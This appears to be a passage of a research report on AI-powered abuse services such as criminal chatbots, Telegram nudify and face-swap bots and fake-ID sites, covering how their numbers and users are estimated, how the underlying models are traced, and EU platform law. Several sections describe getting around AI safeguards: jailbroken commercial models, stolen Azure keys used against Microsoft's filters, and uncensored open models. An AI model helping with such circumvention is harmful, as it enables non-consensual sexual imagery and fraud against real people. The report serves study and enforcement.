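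Haotian also has a Telegram bot in the strict sense. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) describes a free bot that takes two photos from the user and puts the face from one onto the other. The service advertised more than 21,000 active members within days of its announcement. Swapping faces in still pictures has many innocent uses, so that number can't be treated as a count of fraudsters.

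Criminals have used AI voice cloning in real frauds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), a Florida man impersonated a popular online streamer, partly by using AI to mimic his voice, and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. The case doesn't show how much he would have taken without the cloned voice.

The clearest record of a service's effect comes from OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often accept a photo of a passport or driving licence from a new customer, and OnlyFake's pictures looked like photos of real documents lying on a table. According to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, the journalist Joseph Cox bought a fake British passport there in February 2024 and passed the identity check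 at the exchange OKX on his first attempt.

OnlyFake's creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site produced about 10,000 documents or more between 2021 and 2024. Customers could order licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. At the site's price of $15 each, 10,000 documents would have earned only $150,000, so the real number may have been much higher. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

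Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, reports that Nazarenko added generative AI to his business only after it became popular. He began by editing documents by hand, spending up to a week on a single good one. He then made templates, and later built a website that filled in the customer's details automatically. Ordinary automation may therefore have saved most of the labour. Either way, a customer with no skill in forgery could now order a thousand fake documents at once.

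### How much criminals gain

Unit 42 argues that unrestricted models have reduced the skill that cybercrime requires, and that a beginner can now run large campaigns and do in minutes what used to take hours or days. Cisco Talos makes the more modest claim that these models improve familiar attacks but provide no completely new weapons. Both rely largely on the bots' advertising or on what the bots will write on request. This evidence shows that a bot can write a phishing email, but not that anyone has used one to defraud more people.

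Lin and colleagues looked for evidence that their bots had been used for phishing and found none. They compared the bots' output with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages collected from late 2022 onwards, and found nothing similar enough to suggest a common source. The test was weak because the same bot can write many different emails, and the team had only a small sample of them.

Hughes and colleagues studied the buyers instead. They collected 97,895 underground forum threads that mentioned AI, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added threads up to July 2026. Forum users often discussed criminal chatbots, but mostly to ask for free access or speculate about the future. Many said the tools were not very useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. Beginners already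 had ready-made attack programs, which worked better for them than chatbot-written code they couldn't correct. Ordinary chatbots helped skilled users with routine programming, which needs no jailbreak.

The forums also contained evidence that safeguards work. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for commercial models were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Open-weight models stayed jailbroken, but users found them slower and less capable. Trend Micro's testers likewise think criminals keep returning to commercial models because the ones they can run themselves are not as good. Forum users were still finding ways around safeguards in 2026, though with more effort.

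One objection is that successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members love to show off and sell their methods, and do so in areas where AI does help them. This is a fair answer for forum users but less convincing for organised groups, and the researchers accept that their data reveal little directly about deepfakes used against companies and consumers. Haotian's customers, who have paid millions of dollars for the product, would be largely invisible in a study of forums.

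Hughes and colleagues found AI changing fraud only in work that criminals already did in bulk, such as running fake social media accounts and romance scams. One forum user described answering victims with voice messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, with a live deepfake call. The work still took considerable human effort, and forum users complained that potential victims had become more suspicious of automated messages.

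Much of this can be done without a criminal service. OpenAI describes a romance and investment scam, apparently run from Cambodia, that used its models to translate and to write short comments for social media. A request to translate a friendly message looks harmless, so a mainstream chatbot will usually comply. AI can therefore increase fraud even if the bots sold for fraud contribute very little.

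On present evidence, criminal chatbots add little to what a buyer could get from a mainstream chatbot, and some add nothing. Face-swapping and fake-document services probably add more, because they give an unskilled buyer something that would otherwise take expertise or days of work. Cox's purchase showed that the result could pass a real identity check. Their effect on total losses is still unknown. Hughes and colleagues cite one study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before, but such a comparison cannot separate the effects of criminal services, mainstream chatbots and other changes in the same years.

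## Estimating how many bots there are and how many people use them

Telegram has no central directory of bots, so people usually find one through a link in a message. To estimate how many abusive bots exist, researchers follow these links from one public channel to the next, or search for likely keywords and open the results. To estimate how many people use the bots, they add up the monthly user numbers that Telegram displays on some of them, or count the people who post in a few selected groups. These methods have produced figures ranging from 36 to 4 million, but few of them measure the same thing.

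### Following links between public channels

Tsuchiya and colleagues began with two published collections of Telegram channels, one from 2019 that leaned towards right-wing politics and cryptocurrency, and a broader one from 2022. Between 19 May and 18 August 2024, the team's software read the messages in these channels, followed links to other channels, and repeated the process there. It reached 105,970 channels and groups, which held about 809 million messages. Anyone can read a public Telegram channel without joining it. The team did not join any private channels, which require an invitation.

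Bots were easy to recognise because a Telegram bot's username must end in "bot". The messages contained links to 23,886 bots, and five websites that list bots supplied another 8,185, for a total of 32,071.

To find out what the bots did, the software sent each one the standard commands /start and /help and waited five seconds for an answer. Only 7,375 bots answered either command. Some of the others may have been slow or may not have recognised the commands, but bots also fail to answer when their operators aren't running the code. The total of 32,071 therefore counts registered bots, and the number of working bots was probably smaller.

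The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort every bot into one of nine categories. For each bot, the model received the username, description, commands and replies, and some of the messages that linked to it. GPT-4o labelled 11,206 bots as finance, the largest category, and 1,539 (5%) as underground.

Before relying on GPT-4o, two researchers classified 100 random bots. They agreed fairly well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67), and GPT-4o agreed slightly better with their final answers (0.73). But the test provides little evidence about how well GPT-4o identifies underground bots, because the researchers and GPT-4o each found only one in the sample. If 5% of all bots were underground, a random sample of 100 would contain about five on average, and would contain one or none only about 4% of the time. The sample may have contained so few by chance, or GPT-4o may have applied the label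 too often in the full set, so the figure of 1,539 is less certain than it looks.

The sample also depends on who advertises. Ten channels, nine of them devoted to promoting finance bots, accounted for 4,674 of the finance bots. Excluding those bots raises the underground share only to 5.6%.

Telegram had flagged 1,331 of the bots (4%) as scams or fakes after users complained. About 10% of finance bots carried the warning, compared with 1% of the rest. The flagged bots mostly offered free cryptocurrency or promised high returns on a deposit, which doesn't require AI, so the 1,331 are not a count of the AI fraud tools that criminals buy. Adding them to the 1,539 underground bots could count some bots twice. The true number of scam bots may have been higher, because Telegram may have deleted others before the team collected its data.

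The study does give some indication of how common the sales features are, which CIR's investigators could not measure. Among underground bots that supplied a list of their commands, 19% had a command for referrals and 16% had one for payments. Both figures are probably too low, because a bot can offer the same features through buttons instead.

### How many underground bots use AI

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched the bots' descriptions, translated into English, for 45 terms connected with AI, such as "chatgpt" and "ocr" (software that reads text in pictures). They found at least one in 607 descriptions, many of which belonged to harmless bots. Among underground bots the share was about 5%:

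0.05 × 1,539 ≈ 77

Because the published share is rounded to a whole percentage, the actual number could be anywhere from about 69 to 85.

The estimate of 77 is a lower bound on how many underground bots in the sample use AI, provided that GPT-4o labelled them correctly. The most obvious reason is that only 64% of all the bots had a description to search. If underground bots had descriptions as often as the others did, and those without one used AI as often as those with one, the estimate would rise to about 120.

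Even that would miss a nudify bot that was described as undressing people, with no mention of AI. GPT-4o could also have put a nudify bot in the utility category if its operator presented it as a photo editor. About 10% of the utility bots, or roughly 290, had descriptions that included AI, and nobody has checked how many of them would undress people in photos. The team also refused to join private channels, which probably lowered the count further.

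The researchers also examined 100 of the underground bots more closely. Most of the adult-content bots among them offered deepfakes, undressing or face swapping, but the paper does not say how many adult-content bots there were. If there were 20, then more than ten of the 100 made sexual fakes or swapped faces. The same share of the whole underground category would be more than 150 bots, about twice the estimate based on AI terms.

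The figure of 77 is not strictly a minimum for nudify bots, since it might include bots that mention AI but sell stolen data. It is also old, because the team stopped collecting messages in August 2024. The share of active bots that mentioned AI had been rising since early 2023.

### Searching by hand

Journalists and campaigners usually make shorter lists and look at each bot on them. B.T.'s *Chatbots på Telegram kan lave seksuelt materiale med få klik* (2026) reports the newest list, in which the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar identified 36 bots that could make nude pictures and videos of real people. One of the bots offered 165 video scenarios. Digitalt Ansvar reported all 36 to Telegram, and six disappeared during the study. Jarvis gives an older count by WIRED, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, gives a newer one and a count by the Guardian.

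| Count by | Date | What the list contains | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 2024 | At least 50 bots | More than 4 million a month, added up across the bots |
| WIRED | January 2026 | 39 bots and channels | More than 1.4 million accounts |
| The Guardian | January 2026 | 150 groups sharing AI-made sexual images | No figure |
| ISD | March 2026 | At least 36 bots | No figure |
| Digitalt Ansvar | September 2026 | 36 bots | No figure |

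The Guardian's figure of 150 groups is not a count of bots, because their members share a feed of finished pictures that may have come from a bot, a website or somebody's own computer. One bot could also supply dozens of groups.

WIRED's counts from 2024 and 2026 don't show that the trade shrank. The 2026 count covers fewer services, includes channels as well as bots, and measures accounts that had signed up, while the 2024 count measures monthly use.

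When a team lists bots by hand, somebody has confirmed what each bot offers, but the length of the list depends on how long the team searched and in which languages. In the messages that Tsuchiya and colleagues collected, Russian was the most common language around underground bots (20%), ahead of English (14%) and Farsi (12%), so a researcher who searched only in English or Danish could miss much of the market. ISD and Digitalt Ansvar each listed 36 bots, but that may be a coincidence, and their lists could have few bots in common.

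The overlap between two lists would be more informative than their length. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many marked fish are in the next. If there are few, the lake must hold many more fish than they caught. For two lists of 36 bots each, the estimated total is 36 × 36 divided by the number of bots on both lists. The estimate would be 72 bots if the lists had 18 in common, and 216 if they had only six.

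ISD and Digitalt Ansvar published their counts six months apart, and bots come and go too quickly for a comparison over that period. Two teams searching independently in the same week could compare their results to estimate the total number of bots. That estimate would probably still be too low, because both teams would tend to find the same easy-to-find bots.

### Watching selected groups

A list of bots doesn't show how people talk about the bots or share them. AI Forensics' *Harassment As Infrastructure*, published in April 2026, covers eight Italian and eight Spanish groups and channels where people exchange intimate images of women without their consent. AI Forensics, a campaign group that wants the EU to supervise Telegram more strictly, found the groups and channels by searching Telegram, Google and Reddit for slurs and other terms common in these communities, and by following invitation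 links. Thirteen of the 16 were private, so Tsuchiya and colleagues' method would have missed them.

Between 22 December 2025 and 10 February 2026, AI Forensics collected 2,788,751 messages. All but 19,102 came from the Italian groups, so the combined totals for the two countries mostly reflect Italy. The researchers stored a scrambled version of each user's ID so they could recognise the same account across groups without keeping its identity. They counted 24,671 active users.

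An "active user" here is an account that sent at least one message. The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram*, an AFP news agency report, describes almost 25,000 users "who were sharing images", but the count also includes people who only asked for pictures and some women advertising their own paid channels. The count excludes members who never posted, who can be most of a group. In the largest Italian group, 2,813 accounts posted out of 27,058 members, or about 10%. In two other groups the share was 68%.

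The figure also doesn't measure how many people used a nudify bot, because that happens in a separate chat that AI Forensics could not see. The messages mention bots 16,232 times, but these mentions include bots for hacking, spying and finding people's personal details as well as for undressing photos.

Some links appeared to lead to an ordinary website but sent the user back to Telegram. AI Forensics thinks this disguise helps the links get past moderation. Members and channel owners posted such links about 350 times.

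| Where the disguised link led | Share | Approximate number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI "girlfriend" services | 49.71% | 174 |
| Nudify bots | 19.14% | 67 |
| Collections of leaked OnlyFans videos | 4.86% | 17 |
| Other video collections | 0.29% | 1 |
| Nowhere, because the link was broken | 26% | 91 |

Excluding broken links, nudify bots account for about 26% of the posts. The table counts posts rather than bots, so one bot advertised 67 times would produce the same result as 67 bots advertised once. One Spanish channel accounted for about 206 of the 350 posts, so the percentages largely reflect what its owner chose to promote. The posts show that people in these groups advertise nudify bots alongside other sexual services, but they can't be used to estimate what share of Telegram's users, or even of these groups' members, has ever opened one.

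### Why 4 million monthly users are not 4 million people

Telegram shows a monthly user count on some bots, but not consistently. According to a post in the Telegram channel *Official Promotion of Mini Apps and Bots*, the counts had reappeared on some bots. In June 2026, one of the nudify bots Jarvis reviewed showed almost 60,000 monthly users.

WIRED's 2024 figure is the sum of such numbers for at least 50 bots. OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists 14 news items from three days in October 2024, including WIRED's article and an archived copy of it. One headline reads "Four million users of Telegram AI can create deepfake nudes of anyone". The headlines that give a number all repeat WIRED's, so the amount of coverage is not independent confirmation of the figure.

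The trouble with the sum is double counting. Someone who opens two bots in the same month adds one to each bot's number, and so counts twice in the total. If every user opened two bots, 4 million counts would come from 2 million people. More generally:

number of people = total of the monthly counts ÷ average number of bots each person used

With an average of four bots, WIRED's total would represent 1 million people. With ten, it would represent 400,000.

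This average can't be calculated from the displayed numbers, but AI Forensics' data show how large the effect can be in a similar setting. The counts of accounts that posted in each group add up to 39,087, but the researchers' total is 24,671, apparently because many accounts posted in more than one group. Each account appeared in about 1.6 groups on average, so adding the groups together would overstate the number of accounts by 58%. If the users of WIRED's bots overlapped to the same degree, 4 million counts would mean about 2.5 million accounts.

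The overlap between bots could well be greater than that. The free credit for new users gives people who don't want to pay a reason to try one bot after another. Jarvis also found posts that listed links to many bots. When an operator replaces a deleted bot, a customer who moves to the new one may count as a user of both in the same month.

There may be fewer people than accounts, because someone may open several accounts to collect the free credit again. Others may open a bot out of curiosity, look at the menu and leave. Journalists and researchers do this too, and a monthly user count doesn't distinguish these visitors from people who made a fake nude.

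Other errors lead to an undercount. WIRED could include only the bots it found, and a monthly figure leaves out people who used a bot earlier in the year. If Telegram's numbers were right, 4 million is therefore an upper limit for the accounts that used those bots in a month, but not for everyone who has ever used a nudify bot on Telegram.

Even if the average user had opened ten of the bots in a month, which seems like a lot, the figure would still mean that hundreds of thousands of people were involved. Telegram carries every bot's messages, so it could replace this guesswork by counting each account once, however many bots the account has used.

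### Discord and private chats

All of these counts come from Telegram. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* mentions Discord as another place where people can easily find tools for making sexual images without consent, but gives no number. The methods used on Telegram are hard to apply to Discord. Tsuchiya and colleagues could read public Telegram channels without joining them, but most conversation on Discord takes place inside servers that a researcher would first have to join. A bot can also serve a single Discord server whose members have no reason to advertise it elsewhere.

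Counts on Telegram also miss private chats. The word "private" appears 21,045 times in the messages AI Forensics collected, often where someone asks to continue an exchange privately. In the large Italian groups, members posted fewer pictures in the shared chat than earlier research had found. AI Forensics suggests that these groups are now used mainly for recruitment and that most of the images circulate in private channels, possibly because of press scandals and police action. If so, the number of public posts could fall even if abuse does not.

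Outsiders cannot see the chat between a user and a bot. A researcher can sometimes see how many accounts opened the bot last month, but not how many pictures it made or how many women they show. Outsiders see the pictures only when a user shares them or the bot publishes them in a gallery.

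## Finding out which model does the work

Once Telegram has passed a user's request to the operator's server, outsiders can rarely see which model generates the picture or text. The model's origin determines who, besides the operator and Telegram, could have prevented that output or could prevent similar ones in future.

An operator may run an open-weight model much as its developer published it, or a variant that a third party fine-tuned. Other operators buy output from an upstream provider or misuse a commercial model by jailbreaking it or using stolen access.

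| Supply route | Suggestive evidence | Strong evidence | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run by the operator | A new effect appears soon after a model's release; a detector names the model's family | The bot's code names the model | The operator's server |
| Third party's fine-tuned variant | The output resembles what a known variant produces | The variant's file name appears in the code or in network traffic | The operator's server, then the uploader's account at the model host |
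| Upstream provider | Several bots share menus, prices or general error messages | Bots with different owners gain the same new feature, or fail, at the same moment | The provider's customer and billing records |
| Commercial model | The chatbot names its own developer | Requests carry the model's name; the bot stops when the developer retires the model | The developer's request logs |

These routes can overlap, because an upstream provider also has to get its model from somewhere. Someone who traces a bot to a provider knows which company to question next, but may still not know which model it uses.

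### How much a clue is worth

A clue is weaker if something else could easily have produced it. Matching menus, for example, are weak evidence because the operators may have copied the same public code. Jarvis reports that CIR reviewed one example of such code, which showed how little skill someone would need to build a self-hosted nudify bot from public parts.

Some error messages are better evidence than others. "Try again later" could come from any program, but an odd error code or a misspelling that appears in several bots is less likely to be a coincidence, though it may come from shared public code. A watermark with another service's name identifies a seller rather than a model. It suggests that the service made the picture, but the bot's operator could have taken a sample from that service's gallery.

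Jarvis also lists newly introduced features among the signs of a common supplier. If five bots add the same video effect on the same afternoon, they probably buy from one provider or belong to one person, because five independent operators are unlikely to have installed the same model within hours of each other. CIR saw many bots with consecutive numbers in their names, apparently replacements for deleted ones. An investigator should therefore compare wallet addresses, invoice wording and support accounts first. If these match, the bots probably have one owner, and if they differ, a shared supplier becomes more likely. Timing matters because a popular new open-weight model could lead several unconnected operators to add the same effect in the same month.

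A bot's failures can reveal more about which model it uses than its features do. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three criminal chatbots stopped working. Knowing exactly what changed and when gives an investigator much better evidence than two screens that look alike.

### Open-weight models

A Telegram bot that made one kind of sexual video of real people gained 115,016 users in a few weeks, according to 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos*. It had more than 150,000 monthly users when the article appeared. The bot relied on an open video model released only the month before. After publication, Telegram replied to the reporter's request for comment, asked for the bot's name and removed the bot.

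By then, the model's developer could not have withdrawn it in the same way, and another operator could use it in a new bot. Any safeguard that depended on the developer had to be in place before the release.

The case may also involve a third party, since a bot that produces only one sexual effect probably uses a variant that somebody trained for that effect. Some published tools need no such training, however. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics in which seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. An operator using one of those seven would not need to jailbreak it.

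A release date mainly helps rule models out, since a bot cannot use a model that does not exist yet. To choose among the remaining candidates, an investigator can try software that estimates which model made a picture. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector from Hive AI on the sexual fakes they collected from 4chan. For each wholly AI-generated image, they accepted the detector's top-ranked model. For each video, they tested five frames and took the majority answer.

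| Type of fake | Most common model | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated images | Stable Diffusion family, 42.4% | Flux, 15.3% |
| Videos | Wan, 66.5% | Hunyuan, 7.3% |

All four are open-weight. The image results fit other evidence from the same forum, where users also shared links to 4,216 fine-tuned variants. The most common base models were SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model (35.9%), and Flux (29.5%).

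The method fails on the pictures most typical of a nudify bot. When a model replaces only the clothes in a photo, most of the picture is still a real photograph, and the detector often classifies it as real. Cui and colleagues therefore left undressed photos out of this analysis. The detector also identifies only a model's family, so it cannot distinguish the developer's original from a version modified by someone else. The developers of Wan, for instance, report that they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but others can train the model further to make sexual videos, and a result of "Wan" does not show who added that ability.

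### Variants trained by other people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the model variants that anyone could download to make pictures of a particular real person. They collected every model that uploaders to Civitai had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 and found 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found a similar number, 33,804, flagged as imitating a real person.

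About 80% of the "Celebrity" models were small add-on files, which change what a base model draws but cannot draw anything on their own. An operator who uses one therefore depends on both the base model's developer and whoever trained the add-on. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" models, about half had shared only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Few did it for tips, which came to roughly $1,500 across all the models.

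To see which base models people were adapting, Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants imitated an identifiable person, who was a woman in 96% of cases. The number of new "Celebrity" models each month rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out. The researchers think Flux made these models easier to create, which is plausible, though the timing alone does not prove it.

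Uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and 0.2% as "nude". The true share of sexual models could be much higher, because Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Ding and colleagues describe the variants as sexual, but these figures don't establish that most of them were.

Hawkins and colleagues studied model pages rather than bots and made no images, so their work doesn't show which models bots use. A variant that imitates one actress typically requires at least 20 photos of her, but a nudify bot has to work on anyone from a single photo. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 variants that their publishers openly described as sexual, and 864 of these imitated a particular person. The other 587 were for a type of scene or a type of person, so bots are more likely to use them.

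Removing a variant from its original site may not stop a bot that uses it, because the operator may already have a copy or be able to get one elsewhere. Almost all of the sexual variants that Cui and colleagues traced were available from one archive, which keeps models that other sites have removed. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once.

The bots' customers probably do not know which variant they are using. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,049 mentions of one undressing model on 4chan, where users often run models themselves, but only 18 in the six Reddit communities they studied, where people mostly discussed commercial apps. An investigator trying to identify a variant may learn more from people who trade in models than from the bots' customers.

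### Unrestricted language models

For bots that write text, the largest survey of possible models is *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models by June 2024, far too many to install and test one by one, so the team inferred what a model would do from the older model it was based on and the data used to train it. A model's page often lists both. If someone took an unrestricted model and trained it on a collection of harmful answers, the new model is probably unrestricted too, even if its page doesn't mention this.

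The researchers searched Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 well-known open models. These searches, with smaller additions from a model directory and suspicious apps, produced 17,104 language models and 1,309 training datasets. The team linked each model to the models it was derived from and to its training data. They then labelled 2,436 models, half of them unrestricted, and trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions and related models. The network identified 11,598 unrestricted models.

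In cross-validation on the labelled models, precision was 98.85% and recall 98.86%. If the network was equally precise on the whole collection, about 130 of the 11,598 would be wrong. Searching descriptions for words such as "uncensored" did much worse, with a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 74.2%. The correct answers also came from the models' own descriptions and tags, so the test measures how well the network reproduces those labels rather than exactly how well it predicts a model's behaviour.

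The team therefore tested behaviour separately, by sending 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models that it considered unrestricted and 22 that it did not. The unrestricted models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal, and the others answered 23%. "Unrestricted" is therefore a matter of degree, since these models still refused almost a third of the time.

About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, made to run on smaller computers. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that Mistral AI released without moderation. Many people presumably downloaded it for ordinary uses. The survey shows that an operator has plenty of models to choose from, but it gives little indication of how many people use them for crime.

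Lin and colleagues also looked for that use in seven directories of AI tools, where they found 188 web apps that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified models behind 65 of these apps, and 52 of the 65 used at least one unrestricted open model. The paper's abstract refers to hundreds of malicious applications, but the researchers classified only 43 of the web apps and 14 programs on GitHub as providing malicious services. Most of these offered sexual role-play. Many people would not call that a cybercrime, but the researchers found that many of the role-play apps had characters that people could use for child sexual abuse scenarios. Ten web apps offered help with hacking or malicious code.

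Network traffic revealed the models behind 30 of the 52 apps. Settings pages and users' discussions identified the rest. One sexual role-play service had given its two unrestricted models new names, but users on its Discord server had discussed what the models really were. The service also sold access to GPT-4 at a higher price. In all, 41 of the 52 apps used more than one model.

The evidence can also conflict. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites reports that EscapeGPT, a criminal chatbot, ran on the open-weight model GPT-J. The earlier Malla study, which had the same lead author, found the name GPT-3.5 in EscapeGPT's traffic. The seller may have changed models, or the reports may have been wrong. If the reports and the traffic are from the same period, the traffic is better evidence than a seller's advertisement.

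### Output bought from a larger service

In January 2026 WIRED reported that some larger deepfake websites had offered APIs to other people, according to Jarvis. In an article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, members of the team that examined 20 nudify websites in 2024 also write that some sites offer an API for building another nudify site.

Both accounts concern what websites offer. CIR did not publish a case in which it traced a particular Telegram bot to its supplier, so the number of bots that resell this way is unknown. If the practice is common, it matters for enforcement because one provider could be supplying dozens of bots, and closing its API would disable them all, at least until their operators found another supplier.

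Services can also share a system without looking alike. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. Once installed, an app sent a server details about the user, including where the user had come from. The server's reply determined whether the app showed its innocent version or a generator of sexual fakes. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, said that reaching the app through an advertisement on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version.

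Someone who compared the apps' names and descriptions would have missed the connection, and someone who installed one directly from an app store might have seen only the harmless version. Different menus are therefore weak evidence that two services are separate. The discovery showed that the apps were part of one network, but it did not identify the model.

### Stolen access to a commercial model

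The best-documented case of stolen access involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, through its cloud service Azure. Each customer has a key, a string of characters that Microsoft uses to identify the customer's requests and bill for them. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft sues cybercriminals abusing its AI services* reports that in July 2024 Microsoft discovered people using stolen keys to make content that broke its rules.

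Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. In February 2025 it filed Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the group used the keys and custom software to enter its systems, get around its safeguards and generate thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate images of celebrities. It also alleges that some defendants had tools for using Google's cloud service and other companies' AI services. These are allegations, not court findings.

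Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a division of labour much like that of the nudify trade. "Creators" made the tools, "providers" adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels, and "users" made the pictures. Microsoft says the group found the keys in public sources, where customers had exposed them. After the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, members began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a Discord server linked to the sale of stolen keys and a service with more than 3,500 users, though its author may have had reasons to exaggerate.

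The complaint shows that people have resold stolen access to a commercial image model, but not that many bots depend on such access. It does not describe a Telegram bot that sold these pictures, and three of the seven users it describes did not appear to have made forbidden content.

A cloud company can cancel a stolen key and check its logs to confirm which model made a picture. But the logs lead first to the customer whose key was stolen, so an investigator who stopped there would blame a victim of the theft. Microsoft says it learned more about the operation through its lawsuit, but it had still not identified every defendant by February 2025.

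An operator who jailbreaks a commercial model through a paid account is easier to find because the account is their own. The seller of Xanthorox may have worked this way. Google confirmed that Xanthorox used Gemini, but that did not establish how the seller had obtained access.

### How often the model stays unknown

There seems to be no published figure for how many Telegram or Discord bots run on an unidentified model. The closest comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which could not identify any model for 123 of the 188 web apps it examined, or about 65%. In the Malla study, the models behind half of the 14 paid services remained unknown.

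The share is probably higher for bots, because the most productive method does not work on most of them. A web app's exchanges with its model may be visible in the user's browser, but a bot's server contacts the model where the user can't observe it. An investigator might learn more from a bot that opens a web page inside the chat or has a linked website, but the website may use a different model.

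The apps that researchers manage to identify may also be unrepresentative, because a service that advertises its open model is easier to identify than one that hides a stolen key. Of the 65 identified web apps, 80% used an unrestricted open model, while six of the seven identified services in the Malla study used OpenAI models. Operators may have moved from commercial models to open ones after 2023, but the difference could also come from this bias or from the different markets the two studies looked at.

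Anyone with access to the operator's server could usually identify the model, because the server would contain either the model itself or the address of the service that supplies the output. Telegram can help investigators find the server, since Telegram must exchange messages with it and can therefore see a network address. That address may lead to a hosting company, which may know who pays for the machine.

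If the code on the bot's server calls an upstream provider, that provider's records would show which other bots it supplies and where its own model comes from. If the code calls a commercial model, the model's developer can look up the requests. The developer may be able to find them even without the server, using a sample of the output and the time the bot delivered it.

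## What the law requires of the messaging platform

Telegram can delete a nudify bot without knowing which model it uses. Whether the law requires Telegram to do so depends on the country and on whether someone reports a picture or the bot that made it.

Suppose a Telegram bot makes fake nudes, takes payment in Stars and posts some of the results in a public channel, where a woman finds one of herself. She can ask Telegram to delete the picture and to shut down the bot. EU, UK and US law are much clearer about deleting the picture than about shutting down the bot. But if Telegram deletes only the picture, anyone who has her photo can use the bot to make another within a minute.

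### The EU: acting on a notice

The main EU law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to services like Telegram since February 2024. It keeps an older rule called hosting immunity. A company that stores material for its users isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it loses this immunity if it learns of the material and doesn't quickly remove it or block access to it. EU countries may not require platforms to monitor everything their users store or send.

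The woman can give Telegram that knowledge through the notice and takedown process. Under the DSA, hosting companies must let people report illegal material electronically. Her notice should explain why the picture is illegal, give its exact location and her contact details, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. If a careful reader could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal analysis, that the picture is illegal, Telegram counts as knowing about it. Telegram must then decide promptly and tell her the result, but the DSA sets no deadline in hours.

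If Telegram ignores her, it loses a defence, but to win a case she would still need a national law that makes Telegram's conduct unlawful.

She can also send a notice about the bot. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information about an illegal service, so the bot's profile and menu could qualify even if they show no nudity. It is difficult to prove that the service is illegal, especially if the operator calls it a photo editor, but the EU AI Act's ban on systems that make such images should make this easier. A notice doesn't help with pictures that the bot sent only to the people who ordered them, because she hasn't seen them and so can't report them.

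Data protection law may require more. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a fake advertisement that used a woman's photos and presented her as offering sexual services. The court held that the online marketplace should have checked the advertisement for sensitive personal data before publishing it, and that hosting immunity did not excuse the marketplace from data protection duties. A fake nude in a public channel raises a similar problem. Telegram could reply that a messaging app is not a marketplace and that channel owners decide what to post. No court seems to have applied the ruling to a bot's gallery.

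### Belgium and the 45-million threshold

Telegram has its EU legal representative in Belgium, so the Belgian regulator supervises it under the DSA. Virkkunen (2025) confirmed this to the European Parliament on behalf of the European Commission in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, and added that Telegram must follow the DSA's ordinary rules even though the Commission has not designated it a very large online platform.

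The Commission designates a platform when more than 45 million people in the EU use it in an average month. A designated platform must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society and pay for independent audits. The Commission supervises it directly.

The 45 million must be users of an "online platform", which in the DSA means a service that spreads its users' material to the public. Private messaging doesn't count. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), WhatsApp's Channels feature, which broadcasts updates to a wide audience, had reached the threshold. The designation left out WhatsApp's private messages and calls. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had until mid-May 2026 to meet the extra duties.

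Telegram also combines private chats with public channels, and says it is below the threshold. In February 2024 it reported 41 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2024 it gave no number and said only that the parts of its service that might count as an online platform had significantly fewer than 45 million users.

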